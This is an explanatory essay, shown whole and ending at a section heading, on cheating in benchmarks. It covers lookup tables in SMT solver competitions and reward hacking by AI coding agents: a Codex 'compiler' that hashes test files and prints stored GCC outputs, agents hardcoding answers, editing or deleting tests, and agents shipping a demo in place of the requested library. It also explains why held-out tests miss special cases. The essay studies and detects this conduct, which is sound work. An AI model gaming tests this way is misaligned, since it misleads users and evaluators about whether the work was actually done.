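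Reducing a problem to a standard form also has legitimate uses, so finding such a step in a solver's code doesn't prove that the solver looks up answers. Weber used his standard form to look for duplicates among the library's 196,375 problems that ask a single question. He found 21,084 exact copies, and the count rose to 30,799 when he included problems that were scrambled versions of each other. He also found 119 problems with no recorded answer that each matched a problem with one, so the lookup settled them without any solving. Weber remarked that the technique might have a legitimate place in SMT solving.

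### Four requirements that pull against each other

Weber set out what a good scrambler would have to do:

1. The scrambled problem must have the same answer as the original. Otherwise the organizers wouldn't know how to mark it.
2. Scrambling must be efficient. Weber found that even methods whose running time grows with the square of the file size were too slow for the largest problems.
3. Ideally, scrambling shouldn't affect how long solvers take, since any effect would distort the results. Weber accepts that nobody can guarantee this, given how sensitive honest solvers are to renaming.
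4. Without extra information such as the seed, it should be hard to tell whether one problem is a scrambled version of another.

Griggio's scrambler met the first three requirements and failed the last.

Two extreme scramblers show why it is difficult to meet all the requirements at once. One prints the file unchanged. This preserves the answer and solving time and takes almost no computation, but anyone can match the result to the original. The other solves the problem and prints a trivial formula with the same answer. Nobody could trace that formula to its source, but the scrambler would have to solve every problem in the competition, and the trivial formulas would no longer test the solvers.

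The main conflict is between preserving solving times and preventing solvers from recognizing problems. To preserve solving times, Weber wants the scrambler to leave a problem's size and structure largely unchanged, but a cheating solver can use whatever is unchanged to look up the answer. The organizers are also limited in how much they can disguise the structure, because every change must preserve the answer and be quick to make in a file of several gigabytes.

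Weber compares a good scrambler to a one-way function, which is easy to compute and hard to reverse. Cryptographers rely on functions that appear to be one-way, but nobody has proved that any function is. A scrambler's output must also remain a useful test problem, whereas an encrypted message can look like noise.

The requirements also don't prevent a kind of special-casing in which a solver recognizes a family of published problems by size and symbol counts and switches to a strategy tuned to that family. Scrambling barely changes those features. It may turn some < signs into > signs, but the total of the two stays the same. The organizers could disguise the features only by altering the structure that they want to preserve for honest solvers.

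### Permuting the names

Weber's repair is to shuffle the numbers at random after the scrambler assigns them to names, so that f might become x3 and y might become x1. A program can then no longer produce a standard form by putting the parts of a problem in a fixed order, because the order depends on names it can't predict.

Weber then proved how hard matching becomes, by comparing it with a well-known problem about graphs. A graph is a set of points, some of which are joined by lines. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. Weber showed that deciding whether two SMT problems are scrambled versions of each other is exactly as hard, in the technical sense, as deciding whether two graphs are isomorphic. The proof has two halves:

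- *From SMT problems to graphs.* Draw a point for each name and a tree for each assertion, with lines from the tree to the names that it uses. Label the branches where the order of the arguments matters, and leave the others unlabelled. Two SMT problems are scrambled versions of each other exactly when their graphs are isomorphic. Anyone who can compare graphs can therefore match scrambled problems.
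- *From graphs to SMT problems.* Given any graph, declare a true-or-false variable for each point, and for each line assert that its two variables are equal. Two graphs are isomorphic exactly when the resulting SMT problems are scrambled versions of each other. Anyone who can match scrambled problems can therefore compare graphs.

No known algorithm can determine in polynomial time, the usual standard for efficiency, whether two arbitrary graphs are the same apart from the names of their nodes. A fast, general way to match problems scrambled by Weber's scrambler to their originals would be such an algorithm and a major discovery.

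The theorem offers limited protection because it concerns the hardest cases. Comparing graphs is difficult when they are so symmetrical that a program can't tell which points correspond. In Weber's example, f is the only function, x is the only unknown integer, and y appears only after "for every", so a program can identify each name by its role, whatever its number. The example is also so small that the permutation only increases the number of scrambled versions from 192 to 1,152.

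Large industrial formulas contain more repetition, but Weber suspected that matching would be easy enough for many, perhaps all, of the library's existing problems. He also cited László Babai's recent claim to have found an algorithm that compares graphs much faster than earlier ones, even in the worst case. Weber left open whether his scrambler would make recognition impractical.

Schurr and colleagues considered giving each problem in their database of SMT-LIB an identifier that would survive the edits people commonly make to benchmark files. They judged this challenging because of the complex syntax of SMT problems, which is some evidence that recognizing changed problems takes real effort. But a cheating solver would have an easier task, because a scrambler makes a short list of known changes, while people edit files in all sorts of ways.

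The proof also shows that a problem can be hard to recognize even when it is easy to solve. The SMT problems that Weber builds from graphs require only that certain variables be equal, so setting every variable to "true" satisfies them all. A solver could answer `sat` immediately, even for two problems that would be extremely hard to match.

Weber measured how much time the new step adds by scrambling all 196,375 single-question problems. The total scrambling time rose by 28%, and the slowest file took 1,786 seconds to scramble instead of 1,289. He considered this efficient enough for the competition. He didn't measure whether permuted names slow the solvers down.

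### Safeguards outside the scrambler

Weber had no reason to believe that anyone had cheated in this way. He pointed out that winners gain little beyond the recognition of other researchers, which they would risk by cheating. He thought that even with an improved scrambler, the competition might have to rely more on reputation and on people reading the solvers' mostly open-source code than on technical measures.

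Both safeguards are plausible in a small research community whose members compete under their own names. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026) named its solver's components and the researchers behind one of them when it announced that the solver had come first among those for fixed-width binary arithmetic in the 2026 parallel track. Reputation is a weaker safeguard when a score helps sell a product, as the Quake III frame rate did for ATI.

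The competition's rules also forbid a solver from communicating with other machines or reading files it wrote while solving an earlier problem, and the execution software deletes those files after each run. A lookup table would therefore have to be part of the submitted solver. If the solver is open source, a reader looking for a large table of unexplained hashes would have a good chance of finding it.

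Some tracks require more than a one-word answer. In the Model-Validation Track, a solver that answers `sat` must also supply values for all the unknowns, and a separate program checks that they satisfy the problem. In the Unsat-Core Track, a solver must identify a set of assertions that contradict each other, and the organizers test that set with other solvers. To cheat on these tracks, a solver would need to store a whole solution for each problem and translate it into the scrambled version. Translating the values requires matching each new name to the old one, which Weber's permutation also makes harder.

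### The 2025 and 2026 competitions

The current rules still forbid solvers from relying on identifying features, in almost the same words. They describe the problems as "slightly scrambled" and the scrambler as simple. Neither the rules nor the documentation SMT-COMP publishes with the scrambler lists the changes it makes, so neither shows whether it now permutes the names as Weber proposed, but the scrambler's source code is public.

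The organizers also hide the original file names. In most tracks, a solver receives the problem's file name when it starts, and SMT-LIB names can reveal where a problem came from. The files that SMT-COMP (2025) released after the competition have names with a random number, such as `scrambled380969.smt2`. A separate file, which the solvers cannot access, links each one to its original. A special case like ATI's would therefore not work if it relied on recognizing the file name.

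The timing of the seed matters as much as the quality of the scrambler. A developer who knew the seed in advance could scramble the public library with the public scrambler and store the results, and then even a perfect scrambler would be useless. The organizers therefore calculate the seed only after the solvers are final:

1. Each entrant supplies a whole number with its submission.
2. The organizers add up these numbers, leaving out those from their own solvers, and keep the remainder after dividing by 2³⁰ (about a billion).
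3. They add the opening value of the New York Stock Exchange Composite Index, multiplied by 100 and without any remaining decimals.

SMT-COMP was already using entrants' numbers in 2007, when their sum determined which problems were chosen. That year's *Participants* page lists contributions ranging from 42 to 1,548,658,345. By 2016 the competition also used the stock index. According to the timetable in Conchon, Deharbe and colleagues (2016), submissions closed on 29 May and the index value was taken on 30 May.

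The entrants' numbers stop the organizers from choosing a seed that favours a particular solver, which is the purpose given in the rules. But an entrant who saw everyone else's numbers before submitting could choose the total, so the seed also depends on an index value that nobody knows until the exchange opens. In 2025 the entrants' numbers were due on 13 June and the final solvers on 27 June, and the index value came from 30 June. The resulting seed was 757067271.

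The 2026 rules, *21st International Satisfiability Modulo Theories Competition (SMT-COMP 2026)* (Winterer, Jonáš and Kolárik, 2026), keep the same formula but take the index value from "the date specified in the timeline", and the timeline no longer gives one. The intended date was probably 11 June, because final solvers were due on 10 June and another clause lets the competition start once the exchange has opened on the following day.

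The same seed also determines which problems the organizers use. In 2025 they drew half of the problems from any branch of SMT with more than 600. Under the 2026 rules, they draw only 500 plus a tenth of the excess over 1,000 from the largest branches, to save computing time. For a branch with 21,000 problems, the number drawn falls from 10,500 to 2,500. Writing special cases for a handful of problems is now less worthwhile because most of them won't come up, but a table of answers to the whole library would work as well as before.

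The answers have also become easier to obtain recently. Schurr and colleagues have put the library's recorded answers and the surviving results of past competitions into one public database, mainly to help researchers choose problems and compare solvers. A page on the SMT-LIB website shows, for example, that five of the six entrants given one problem in 2009 answered `sat`. The competition now also uses problems with no recorded answer, but these are a poor substitute for fresh instances because it counts any definite answer to them as correct, unless two otherwise reliable solvers disagree, in which case it drops the problem.

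In 2026 the organizers also began to draw problems from the previous year's release of the library. The library's maintainers explain in *Call for Benchmarks 2026* (Schurr, 2026) that developers used to have only about a month to work on new problems before the competition. The change is fairer to developers, but every problem in the competition has now been public for longer. Winterer and colleagues also require anyone who enters a modified version of another group's solver to submit the source code. Their stated reason is that others should be able to build on the improvements, though the code is equally useful for finding special cases.

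SMT-COMP scrambles its problems to prevent cheating. It runs solvers only on the scrambled versions, so it doesn't measure whether their performance drops from the originals, which could reveal cheating. But the organizers make the solvers public, and for 2025 they also released the scrambled files, the seed and the links to the originals. Anyone can run a 2025 entrant on an original and its scrambled version and compare the results, or scramble the original again with another seed.

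The new timetable also makes a fresh-instance test possible. The 2026 solvers were final on 10 June, but contributors could submit problems for the library's next release until 25 June. A problem that first became public between those dates is fresh for every 2026 solver, unless its contributor also worked on one of them.

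## A C compiler that was a table of answers, exposed by new test programs

Weber wrote his lookup program to warn the organizers of a competition. In 2026 an AI coding agent produced a similar program when asked for a C compiler. A compiler translates source code into instructions that a computer can run, and it should work on any valid program in its language. The agent's compiler worked on a few dozen programs, all of which the agent had seen in advance.

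### Visible tests, held-out tests and the gap between them

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gives coding agents 30 programming tasks. The smallest, a parser for the JSON data format, takes about 1,500 lines in the reference version, and the largest, an operating-system kernel, takes about 110,000. For each task, the agent receives a written specification, some starter code and visible tests, which it can run repeatedly while revising its program. Zhao and colleagues then run held-out tests, which the agent never sees and which combine the features that the visible tests check one at a time. An average task has 59 visible tests and 93 held-out ones.

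Their measure is a simple subtraction:

gap = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate

This is a drop in score from the visible tests, which serve as the originals, to the held-out tests. The specification already requires every combination that the held-out tests use, so a program that follows it should pass both sets. A reference program for each task passes both, so passing both is at least possible. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a gap above zero "reflects the agent gaming the proxy". They call this reward hacking, the usual term for raising a measured score without achieving what the score is meant to measure.

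### How the compiler scored 97% and 0%

The compiler task has 46 visible tests and 299 held-out ones. In one run, OpenAI's coding agent Codex found a way to pass the visible tests without compiling anything. It ran the visible test programs through GCC, a widely used C compiler already installed on the machine, and stored the outputs in a table. Its own 2,900-line "compiler" then did the following with each source file:

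1. It computed a hash of the source code.
2. It looked up that hash in the table.
3. It wrote a small assembly program that printed the stored output.

The resulting program produced the right output when run. The compiler passed 97% of the visible tests and 0% of the held-out ones. In the key-and-fallback model, the table covered nearly all the original tests and the fallback got nothing right.

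The 0% is slightly surprising, because 61 of the held-out tests contain invalid programs that a compiler should reject. A compiler that rejected every file it didn't recognize would presumably have passed those and scored about 20%, so Codex's fallback apparently didn't reject unrecognized files properly.

Codex could also have written a program that passed each file to GCC when somebody used it. Such a program would have done very well on the held-out tests wherever GCC was installed, with a gap close to zero, but Codex would still not have written a compiler. The held-out tests exposed the table because it didn't contain the answers to them.

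### Why the search discarded a real compiler

Codex had written a genuine compiler earlier in the same run. AIDE chose between the two programs. It is a search program that asks the agent for several drafts, picks the most promising one based on visible score, and asks the agent to debug or improve it.

| Candidate | Lines of code | Visible tests | Held-out tests | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real compiler | 7,900 | 53% | 43% | 10 points |
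| Lookup table | 2,900 | 97% | 0% | 97 points |

AIDE has no access to the held-out scores, so it had no basis for selecting the real compiler over the table. The table was also an easier way to gain points. With 46 visible tests, each new entry adds about two percentage points, whereas a real compiler may need a whole new feature to pass one more test.

A developer could reduce this risk by setting some tests aside and using them only to choose between candidates. The real compiler beats the table of answers by 43 to 0 on the held-out scores. Searching for longer is less promising. Zhao and colleagues found that the typical gap stayed above zero throughout the search, and that the largest gaps often grew. In an earlier version of the work, agents optimized GPU kernels for up to 100 steps. The share of tasks with a speed-up on the visible measure exceeded the share with a real speed-up by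 26 percentage points after 10 steps and by 58 after 100.

### A comment should have been enough

A tester could have exposed this compiler without the 299 new tests by adding a comment to the end of each visible test program and running the 46 tests again. Compilers ignore comments, so the correct outputs would stay the same, but every hash would change. If the key was a hash of the whole source file, the score should have fallen from 97% to about zero. This is an inference from how the table worked, as Zhao and colleagues don't report trying it.

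Renaming a variable should have had the same effect, but it takes a little more care because a C program can print its variables' names. GCC could have served as the control solver. If it still produced the expected outputs from the edited files, the edits were harmless. The real 7,900-line compiler should also have stayed at 53%.

A more careful cheat would have removed comments and standardized the variable names before computing the hash, as Weber's program did with logic problems. The tester could then have changed a number that the test program prints. That would also change the correct output, but GCC can produce the new one. Testing a compiler is easier in this respect than testing a logic solver, because a tester who already has a good compiler can get correct answers to new problems with almost no effort.

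Inspecting the code by hand, as Zhao and colleagues did with generated programs, would also have worked, because a long table of hashes and stored outputs is easy to distinguish from a compiler.

### A database whose features didn't work together

SQL is a language for asking questions about tables of data. Its JOIN command matches rows from two tables, GROUP BY collects rows into groups, and HAVING keeps only the groups that meet a condition. In the SQL database task, agents often wrote separate code for each command, and each piece passed the visible tests for that command.

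One agent's program passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the held-out ones. It failed on held-out tests that used several commands in one query, such as a query that joins a table of employees to a table of departments, groups the result by a column from the joined table, and then filters the groups. The program's grouping code couldn't find columns that came from the join, and the program had no shared record of which columns existed at each stage.

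The 65-point gap is large, but nothing in the description suggests that the program recognized its test inputs. If a tester renamed the tables and columns in the visible queries, the program should still have scored 100%. Zhao and colleagues say that the agent was not deliberately reward hacking and that the failure arose naturally from working on one feature at a time, though their measure still counts it as reward hacking.

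The two programs would also differ on new tests that each check a single feature. Zhao and colleagues didn't run such tests, but the lookup compiler would fail them and the SQL program would probably pass most of them. The held-out tests are both new and more demanding than the visible ones, so we can't tell from a low score which difference caused it.

### How common the exploits were, and what made the gap grow

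Zhao and colleagues sorted the generated programs into genuine solutions, programs whose features didn't work together, programs that missed unusual cases, and deliberate exploits. Exploits were rare, and failures to combine features or handle unusual cases accounted for much more of the gap. Weaker models produced more programs whose features didn't work together than stronger models did.

Nearly every model passed almost all the visible tests, but weaker models did much worse on the held-out ones. Stronger models could also have large gaps between visible and held-out scores. Anthropic's agent Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, had average gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points under each of three search methods.

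The gap also grew with the size of the task. Zhao and colleagues found that the 90th-percentile gap, which only one run in ten exceeds, rose by about 27 points (28 in their abstract) for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks of under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks of over 25,000. But program length accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

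They explain the growth by the number of ways features can interact. Ten features form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, so tests that check features one by one cover less and less of what can go wrong. This explanation is plausible, but it would apply equally to an honest programmer who had only those tests, so it is no reason to think that agents recognize test inputs more often in large projects.

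If the visible tests are too narrow, adding broader ones should help. Zhao and colleagues tried this by adding visible tests that combined features, and then tests about as difficult as the held-out ones, while leaving the held-out set unchanged. The results were mixed:

- On the SQL database, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 when they added tests that combined features. The task has only 11 held-out tests, so each is worth about nine points and the improvement amounts to roughly three tests.
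- On the C compiler, the gap rose by 25 points. Zhao and colleagues think the agent struggled to satisfy a larger set of tests that made conflicting demands on closely connected code.
- On several other tasks, the gap barely moved.

They conclude that more tests help when an agent is capable of the work but has had no sign that something is missing. That seems right for the SQL database, but a lookup table would grow to cover the extra tests.

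### Claude's C Compiler on tests it wasn't built for

Zhao and colleagues also tested Claude's C Compiler, which was not built for SpecBench. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote it, and the main test set during its development was GCC's "torture tests", a collection of more than 900 C programs that compiler developers use to check their work. On SpecBench, the compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones, a gap of 14.5 points. The median gap was 55 points for agents that attempted the same task under AIDE.

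In almost all of the failures, the compiler accepted an invalid program. For example, it compiled one program that passed three numbers to a function that takes two, and another that declared the same variable twice. The torture tests check that correct programs produce correct output, so they had never exposed this weakness.

The 14.5 points depend heavily on which tests happen to be in the held-out set. Of the 299 tests, 150 come from the torture tests, so half of the set wasn't really held out for this compiler. A further 61 are the invalid programs, and the remaining 88 are valid programs that combine features. Leaving out one group or another changes the result completely:

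| Held-out tests counted | Pass rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| All 299 | 83.3% | 14.5 points |
| Valid programs only | over 97% | under 1 point |
| All except the torture tests | about 66% | about 31 points |

(The last row assumes that the compiler passes all 150 torture tests, since Zhao and colleagues say it passes the full collection.) The compiler is the same in every row, so the gap mostly reflects how many invalid programs the testers included.

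Zhao and colleagues say that a person supervised the compiler's development continuously, and they use the case to argue that human guidance doesn't prevent reward hacking. But Carlini, the person they refer to, reports in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that 16 copies of Claude worked for two weeks without active human intervention, at a cost of just under $20,000. He put most of his own effort into the tests and the harness. He also gives the compiler's length as 100,000 lines, against 186,000 in *SpecBench*, and its pass rate on the torture tests as 99%. He planned to let Claude continue, so the compiler may have grown and improved after he wrote, but that wouldn't explain the disagreement about supervision.

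By Carlini's account, the compiler can build the Linux kernel, the database SQLite and the game *Doom*, which a table of stored outputs couldn't do. But these programs aren't held-out tests, since the agents used several of them, including Linux, to find and fix mistakes. Carlini also acknowledges that Claude "simply cheats" on one part, the 16-bit code needed to start Linux on PC processors. Claude couldn't make that code small enough, so the compiler calls GCC to produce it.

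### Random programs as fresh instances

In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026), who built the Clang compiler, reviewed the source code. He found a competent textbook design, but thought several choices looked like attempts to pass tests rather than to build general tools. He expected the compiler to do poorly outside its test suite, and thought its bug reports seemed to confirm this.

Twelve days later, Regehr (2026) published a more direct check. His research group wrote Csmith and YARPGen, two programs that generate random C programs for testing compilers. To provide correct answers for these fresh instances, YARPGen works out what each program should print while generating it. Csmith can't do that, so the tester compiles each program with two compilers, or with two settings of the same compiler, and compares the results.

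According to figures Regehr took from the project's bug tracker, Claude's C Compiler mistranslated 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs. These are high error rates for a compiler, but the lookup table would have failed on every program.

Regehr then tried to find out how extensive the faults were. Whenever YARPGen found a failure, he used another tool to shorten the failing program to a few lines and asked Codex to fix the compiler. One of the shortened programs did little more than divide 3,357,492,005 by 3 and print the result. Many of the faults concerned conversions between signed and unsigned numbers, or between 32-bit and 64-bit ones. After 11 fixes, about 200,000 new YARPGen programs produced no further errors, and neither did about 200,000 from Csmith.

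The small number of repairs is good evidence against special-casing. Regehr points out that the compiler could easily have been so specialized for its original tests that its design couldn't handle C in general. Eleven fixes would then have achieved little, and the lookup table could only have been fixed by replacing it with a compiler. Codex's fixes can't have been special cases either, because patches that recognized only the shortened programs would not have helped with 200,000 new ones. Lattner was right that the compiler made many errors outside its test suite, but those errors were shallow for the kinds of program the two generators produce.

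Some failures on new programs are normal even for compilers that people rely on every day. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) spent three years testing compilers with Csmith and reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. However, Regehr considers the faults in Claude's compiler much more basic than the ones he usually finds in GCC.

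A run without failures also doesn't show that a compiler is free of bugs. Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr (2020) explain that a generator eventually stops finding bugs because its biases keep it from testing parts of the compiler that may still contain many. After Csmith had apparently stopped finding new bugs in GCC and LLVM, the software on which Clang is built, other methods found many more. Both generators also produce programs that are meant to run, so even 200,000 tests would never reveal that Claude's compiler accepts invalid programs, a weakness that SpecBench found with 61 tests.

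### Does a gap above zero show gaming?

The lookup-table run itself provides the best evidence against this claim: Zhao and colleagues describe the discarded 7,900-line compiler as genuine, yet it had a gap of 10 points. An unfinished but genuine program can easily do better on single features than on combinations, because it may handle two features correctly but mishandle them together. The reference programs show only that a complete solution would have no gap, so they don't settle the question. A useful comparison would be human programmers working from the same specification and visible tests, without access to the other tests.

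The same difficulty is clearer in the earlier version of the work, which counted a GPU kernel as reward hacking if it sped up its own operation but not the training of a whole AI model. 73.8% of the optimizations met that definition. But speeding up an operation that takes up little of the training time barely changes the total, so an honest improvement could count as a hack.

Zhao and colleagues are more cautious about small gaps. They acknowledge that their held-out tests are finite, so a small gap doesn't prove that a program is correct, and that they studied only 30 tasks with a limited set of agents and search methods. The gap is also zero when a compiler fails every test, as some of the agents' compilers did.

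An agent can also pass hidden tests without delivering what its user requested. *Building to the Test* (2026) describes coding agents that were asked to build a software library, a collection of code for other programs to use. When the agents could check their work against the tests, they put the behaviour being tested into a throwaway demonstration program and left the library unused or missing. The demonstration might have passed more tests too. One of the paper's checks is a no-op ablation, which replaces a component, in this case the library, with code that does nothing. If the demonstration still works afterwards, it doesn't depend on the library.

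## Special cases inside a working program, and why held-out tests often miss them

The lookup-table compiler was easy to expose because it could do nothing except look up answers. A program that does most of its job properly and stores only a few answers is much harder to catch. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) gives the example of a function that is meant to check whether a number is prime but contains the line `if x == 7: return False`. If the rest of the function is correct, it gives the right answer for every number except 7, so a held-out test fails only if it includes 7.

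The line makes the function worse, since 7 is prime. An agent has a reason to write it because the benchmark's designers changed the test to require the wrong answer. They altered existing coding benchmarks this way so that no correct program could pass, and any agent that passes must have cheated. They report cheating rates of 39% to 76% across five models. The method needs no held-out tests, but it works only on tasks that the tester has deliberately spoiled, so it can't show how often agents special-case when the tests are right.

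### How often agents hardcoded answers in EvilGenie

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EVILGENIE*, gave agents tasks that they could mostly solve honestly. They took 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, and set up a folder for each with four files:

- the problem description
- a template for the solution
- a list of test cases with their expected outputs
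- a script that runs the tests

The agent had ten minutes and could read, edit and run any of these files. When a test failed, the script printed the input and the expected output. An agent could therefore copy the expected outputs into its program, have the program read them from the test file, or edit the tests. Gabor and colleagues withheld 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten, without telling the agents.

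They tested coding agents from three companies, using 2025 models: Codex with GPT-5, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Nine of the problems were faulty because their tests contradicted the description or accepted only one of several valid answers. The answer to one problem is a pair of numbers. For the input 1, its test accepts only 20250126 and 1, although any positive integer could replace 20250126, so a program can hardly pass without storing the answer.

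Hardcoding was rare on the 145 sound problems. Claude Code did it three times, Codex once and Gemini CLI never. On the nine faulty problems, Codex hardcoded answers to four, Claude Code to three and Gemini CLI to two. Gabor and colleagues also ran seven models in a common harness and found no clear overall trend with release date, although Claude Sonnet 3.7 gamed the sound problems much more than the other models did.

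For the sound problems, Claude Code also submitted 30 programs that Gabor and colleagues call heuristics, which work for many of the tests without solving the problem in general. One tried every possibility when the input was 3 or smaller and printed 0 for anything larger. Claude wrote in a code comment that most test cases with large inputs "likely have answer 0". Like the three-point check in the Datasets library, such a program uses a rule that fits the tests better than it fits the problem, though the program doesn't recognize any particular input. Gabor and colleagues count heuristics as undesirable but not as reward hacking.

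### What the three detectors caught

Gabor and colleagues compared three ways of detecting gaming. The first used held-out tests and flagged any program that passed all the visible tests but failed at least one held-out test. The second flagged any change to the test files. The third used AI judges, who read the problem description and the submitted program, but not the test cases, and classified the program as reward hacking, a heuristic or a legitimate attempt. People then reviewed the 27 suspicious submissions.

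A single held-out failure is a low threshold. Gabor and colleagues chose it because agents often combine a general algorithm with some form of gaming, and so pass many of the held-out tests. Adding up the three agents' results on the 145 sound problems gives this picture:

| Type of submission | Passed all tests | Passed visible tests only | Failed a visible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate attempt | 258 | 4 | 132 |
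| Hardcoded answers | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Heuristic | 3 | 3 | 25 |
| Edited or deleted test files | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The held-out tests flagged the nine programs in the middle column, four of which were honest. Three of those four were too slow for the largest test case, and one had missed an unusual case. On the nine faulty problems, the tests flagged five more programs, all of them gaming.

On sound problems, the held-out tests caught both hardcoded programs that passed the visible tests, since each failed at least one held-out test. The other two were missed because they failed some visible tests too. Claude had stored only a few of the answers, and in many such cases it went on to try a proper solution. A tester who looks for gaming only among passing programs will miss these attempts.

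Three heuristics also passed all the tests. LiveCodeBench's test cases were badly distributed, and the held-out tests were a random sample of those cases, so the held-out tests had the same weakness. On the faulty problems, one hardcoded program by each agent passed all the tests.

The check for edited files flagged six submissions, all by Gemini CLI. In five, the agent had deleted the tests after passing them, apparently out of a habit of cleaning up. In the sixth, it had changed the test script and removed the time limit, but its program was correct. The check does not detect answers stored in the program itself.

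The AI judges did best. On the sound problems, GPT-5 raised one false alarm on the Codex and Claude submissions and missed no known case of gaming. GPT-4.1 and an older Claude Sonnet 3.5 made no errors, while GPT-3.5 Turbo missed four cases. Whenever a program failed only held-out tests and GPT-5 called it legitimate, GPT-5 was right. Gabor and colleagues conclude from this that held-out tests added very little to a good judge.

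That conclusion rests on few cases. Their tables show 11 instances of gaming by Codex and Claude (they give the total as 12), and only four of the 11 were on sound problems. They also checked only a sample of the submissions that no detector had flagged, so a hardcoded program that got past every detector would probably have counted as honest instead of as a miss.

Contest programs are also short, which makes them easy to judge. According to Gabor and colleagues, *ImpossibleBench* found that AI judges did substantially worse on SWE-bench, where agents repair real software, than on LiveCodeBench. Held-out tests also usually cost less to run than AI judges, and an agent can't sway them by putting instructions to a judge in its program.

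### Why a good fallback hides a special case

When an agent adds a few stored answers to a working program, that program becomes the fallback in the key-and-fallback model, and the score drops less if the program is better.

Suppose an agent writes an algorithm that is right on 90% of all inputs. The algorithm passes 27 of 30 visible tests, and the agent hardcodes the expected outputs for the other three, so the program passes all 30. A tester then runs 20 random held-out tests, none of which repeats a stored input. The general algorithm answers all 20 and should fail about two. It has a 27% chance of failing exactly one and a 12% chance of failing none.

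| Accuracy of the general algorithm | Average failures in 20 held-out tests | Chance of no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 0% |
| 50% | 10 | about one in a million |
| 90% | 2 | 12% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 82% |

The top row describes a pure lookup table. Gabor and colleagues used at most ten held-out tests per problem. With ten tests, the 90% program would fail one on average and pass all ten about a third of the time.

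Even two failures wouldn't show that the program contains stored answers. Suppose an honest developer's first draft fails the same three visible tests. She repairs the three faults properly and stops when all 30 tests pass. Her program may still mishandle kinds of input that no visible test includes. If those make up 10% of all inputs, her program also passes every visible test and fails about two of the 20 held-out ones. Gabor and colleagues' held-out tests flagged four honest programs, each of which had failed just one held-out test.

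Running thousands of held-out tests would measure both error rates more precisely, but wouldn't tell the two programs apart, because the rates are the same. The programs differ in where they go wrong. The honest developer repaired the three faults that caused failures on the visible tests. The agent's algorithm still has them, and they probably affect similar inputs too.

A tester who knew which three answers were stored could try one similar input for each. If each input has a 70% chance of triggering the old fault, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.3³, or about 97%, compared with 88% for the 20 random tests. If the algorithm is right 99% of the time, the random tests have only an 18% chance of producing a failure, while the three chosen tests could still have about a 97% chance.

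### Changing the inputs that the code singles out

The tester has to read the code to find out which inputs to change. Yao and colleagues combine reading and testing in TestJack, their tool for auditing programs that have already passed a benchmark. They instruct an AI agent to collect the numbers and text strings in the submitted code and compare them with those in the official tests. The agent also looks for branches that run only on the exact inputs the tests use. It then changes those inputs slightly and runs the program again.

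What counts as a slight change depends on why the original input was difficult. Take a function that returns the number of days in a year. Years divisible by 4 are leap years, except those ending in 00 that are not divisible by 400. Suppose an agent omits the exception, fails a visible test for 1900 and adds a line that returns 365 for that year. Changing 1900 to 1901 reveals nothing, because the function handles 1901 correctly. Changing it to 1800 or 2100 produces the wrong answer, 366. Random years are a poor test because the function is wrong on only five of the 800 years from 1601 to 2400, so 20 random years from that range have about a 12% chance of including one.

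The prime-number function handles the primes near 7 correctly but has a wrong answer stored for 7 itself. To find the error, a tester who runs the function on 7 only has to compare the result with the definition of a prime.

The same approach works when a branch depends on something other than a particular input. Yao and colleagues show a submission for a task that required compressing a snapshot of a program's state to less than a baseline size. The code compressed the data properly, but if the result was still too large, it cut bytes off the end until the file was one byte shorter than the baseline and could no longer be decompressed. The official test measured only the length, and the submission would have passed more tests of length too. Anyone who had read the branch would know to try decompressing the result.

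The audit agent still has to confirm each suspicion with a test, using the benchmark's reference solution as the control solver. A second AI agent then checks that the task description requires the tested behaviour, so that a submission doesn't fail just for differing from the reference.

### What reading the submissions added

Yao and colleagues audited 4,487 submissions that had passed one of five coding benchmarks, and rejected 1,545 of them, or 34.4%. The models were recent, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Counting all attempts, including those that had failed from the start, the success rate fell from 50.6% to 33.2%. The results varied widely by benchmark:

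| Benchmark | Passing submissions | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 7.6% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 18.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 29.2% |
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 43.5% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 53.6% |

These rates include every kind of unmet requirement, not just special-casing, and Yao and colleagues don't count hardcoding separately. In one rejected submission, the agent added a field for the locations of album artwork to a music program but didn't create the database column to store them. The official test checked only whether the program could find an image file in a folder.

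A smaller version of the audit gives more direct evidence of how much reading the code helps. An AI agent first writes extra tests for a task without seeing any submissions, as the author of a held-out test set would. It then audits up to three randomly chosen submissions per task that still pass, and runs any new tests on all the others. Yao and colleagues tried this on three of the benchmarks. The tests written in advance reproduced 13.4% of the full audit's rejections, and adding the tests written after reading submissions raised that to 72.4%. SWE-ABS, an existing tool that strengthens a benchmark's tests in advance, reproduced 9.9%.

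A task on storing website cookies shows where the difference comes from. Of 42 passing submissions, 11 failed tests written in advance. The audit agent then read three of the remaining submissions and wrote four more tests, which another 13 submissions failed. One of the three sent cookies meant only for HTTPS, the encrypted web protocol, over a second encrypted protocol as well. A tester has little reason to try that protocol before seeing code that mentions it.

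The comparison somewhat favours reading, because the full audit used as the yardstick also reads the code. Only about half of the submissions that the cheaper version rejected had also failed the full audit. Yao and colleagues attribute this mainly to vague task descriptions, which let a test based on one reasonable interpretation fail submissions based on another. But the proportion was the same with and without the tests written after reading submissions, so by this measure reading found about five times as many faults without making the verdicts less reliable.

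Reading every submission is also more expensive. The cheaper version cost $4,037, which Yao and colleagues report is 84.6% less than the full audit of the same submissions. That implies the full audit of 2,931 submissions cost about $26,000, or $9 each.

### Telling harmless constants from stored answers

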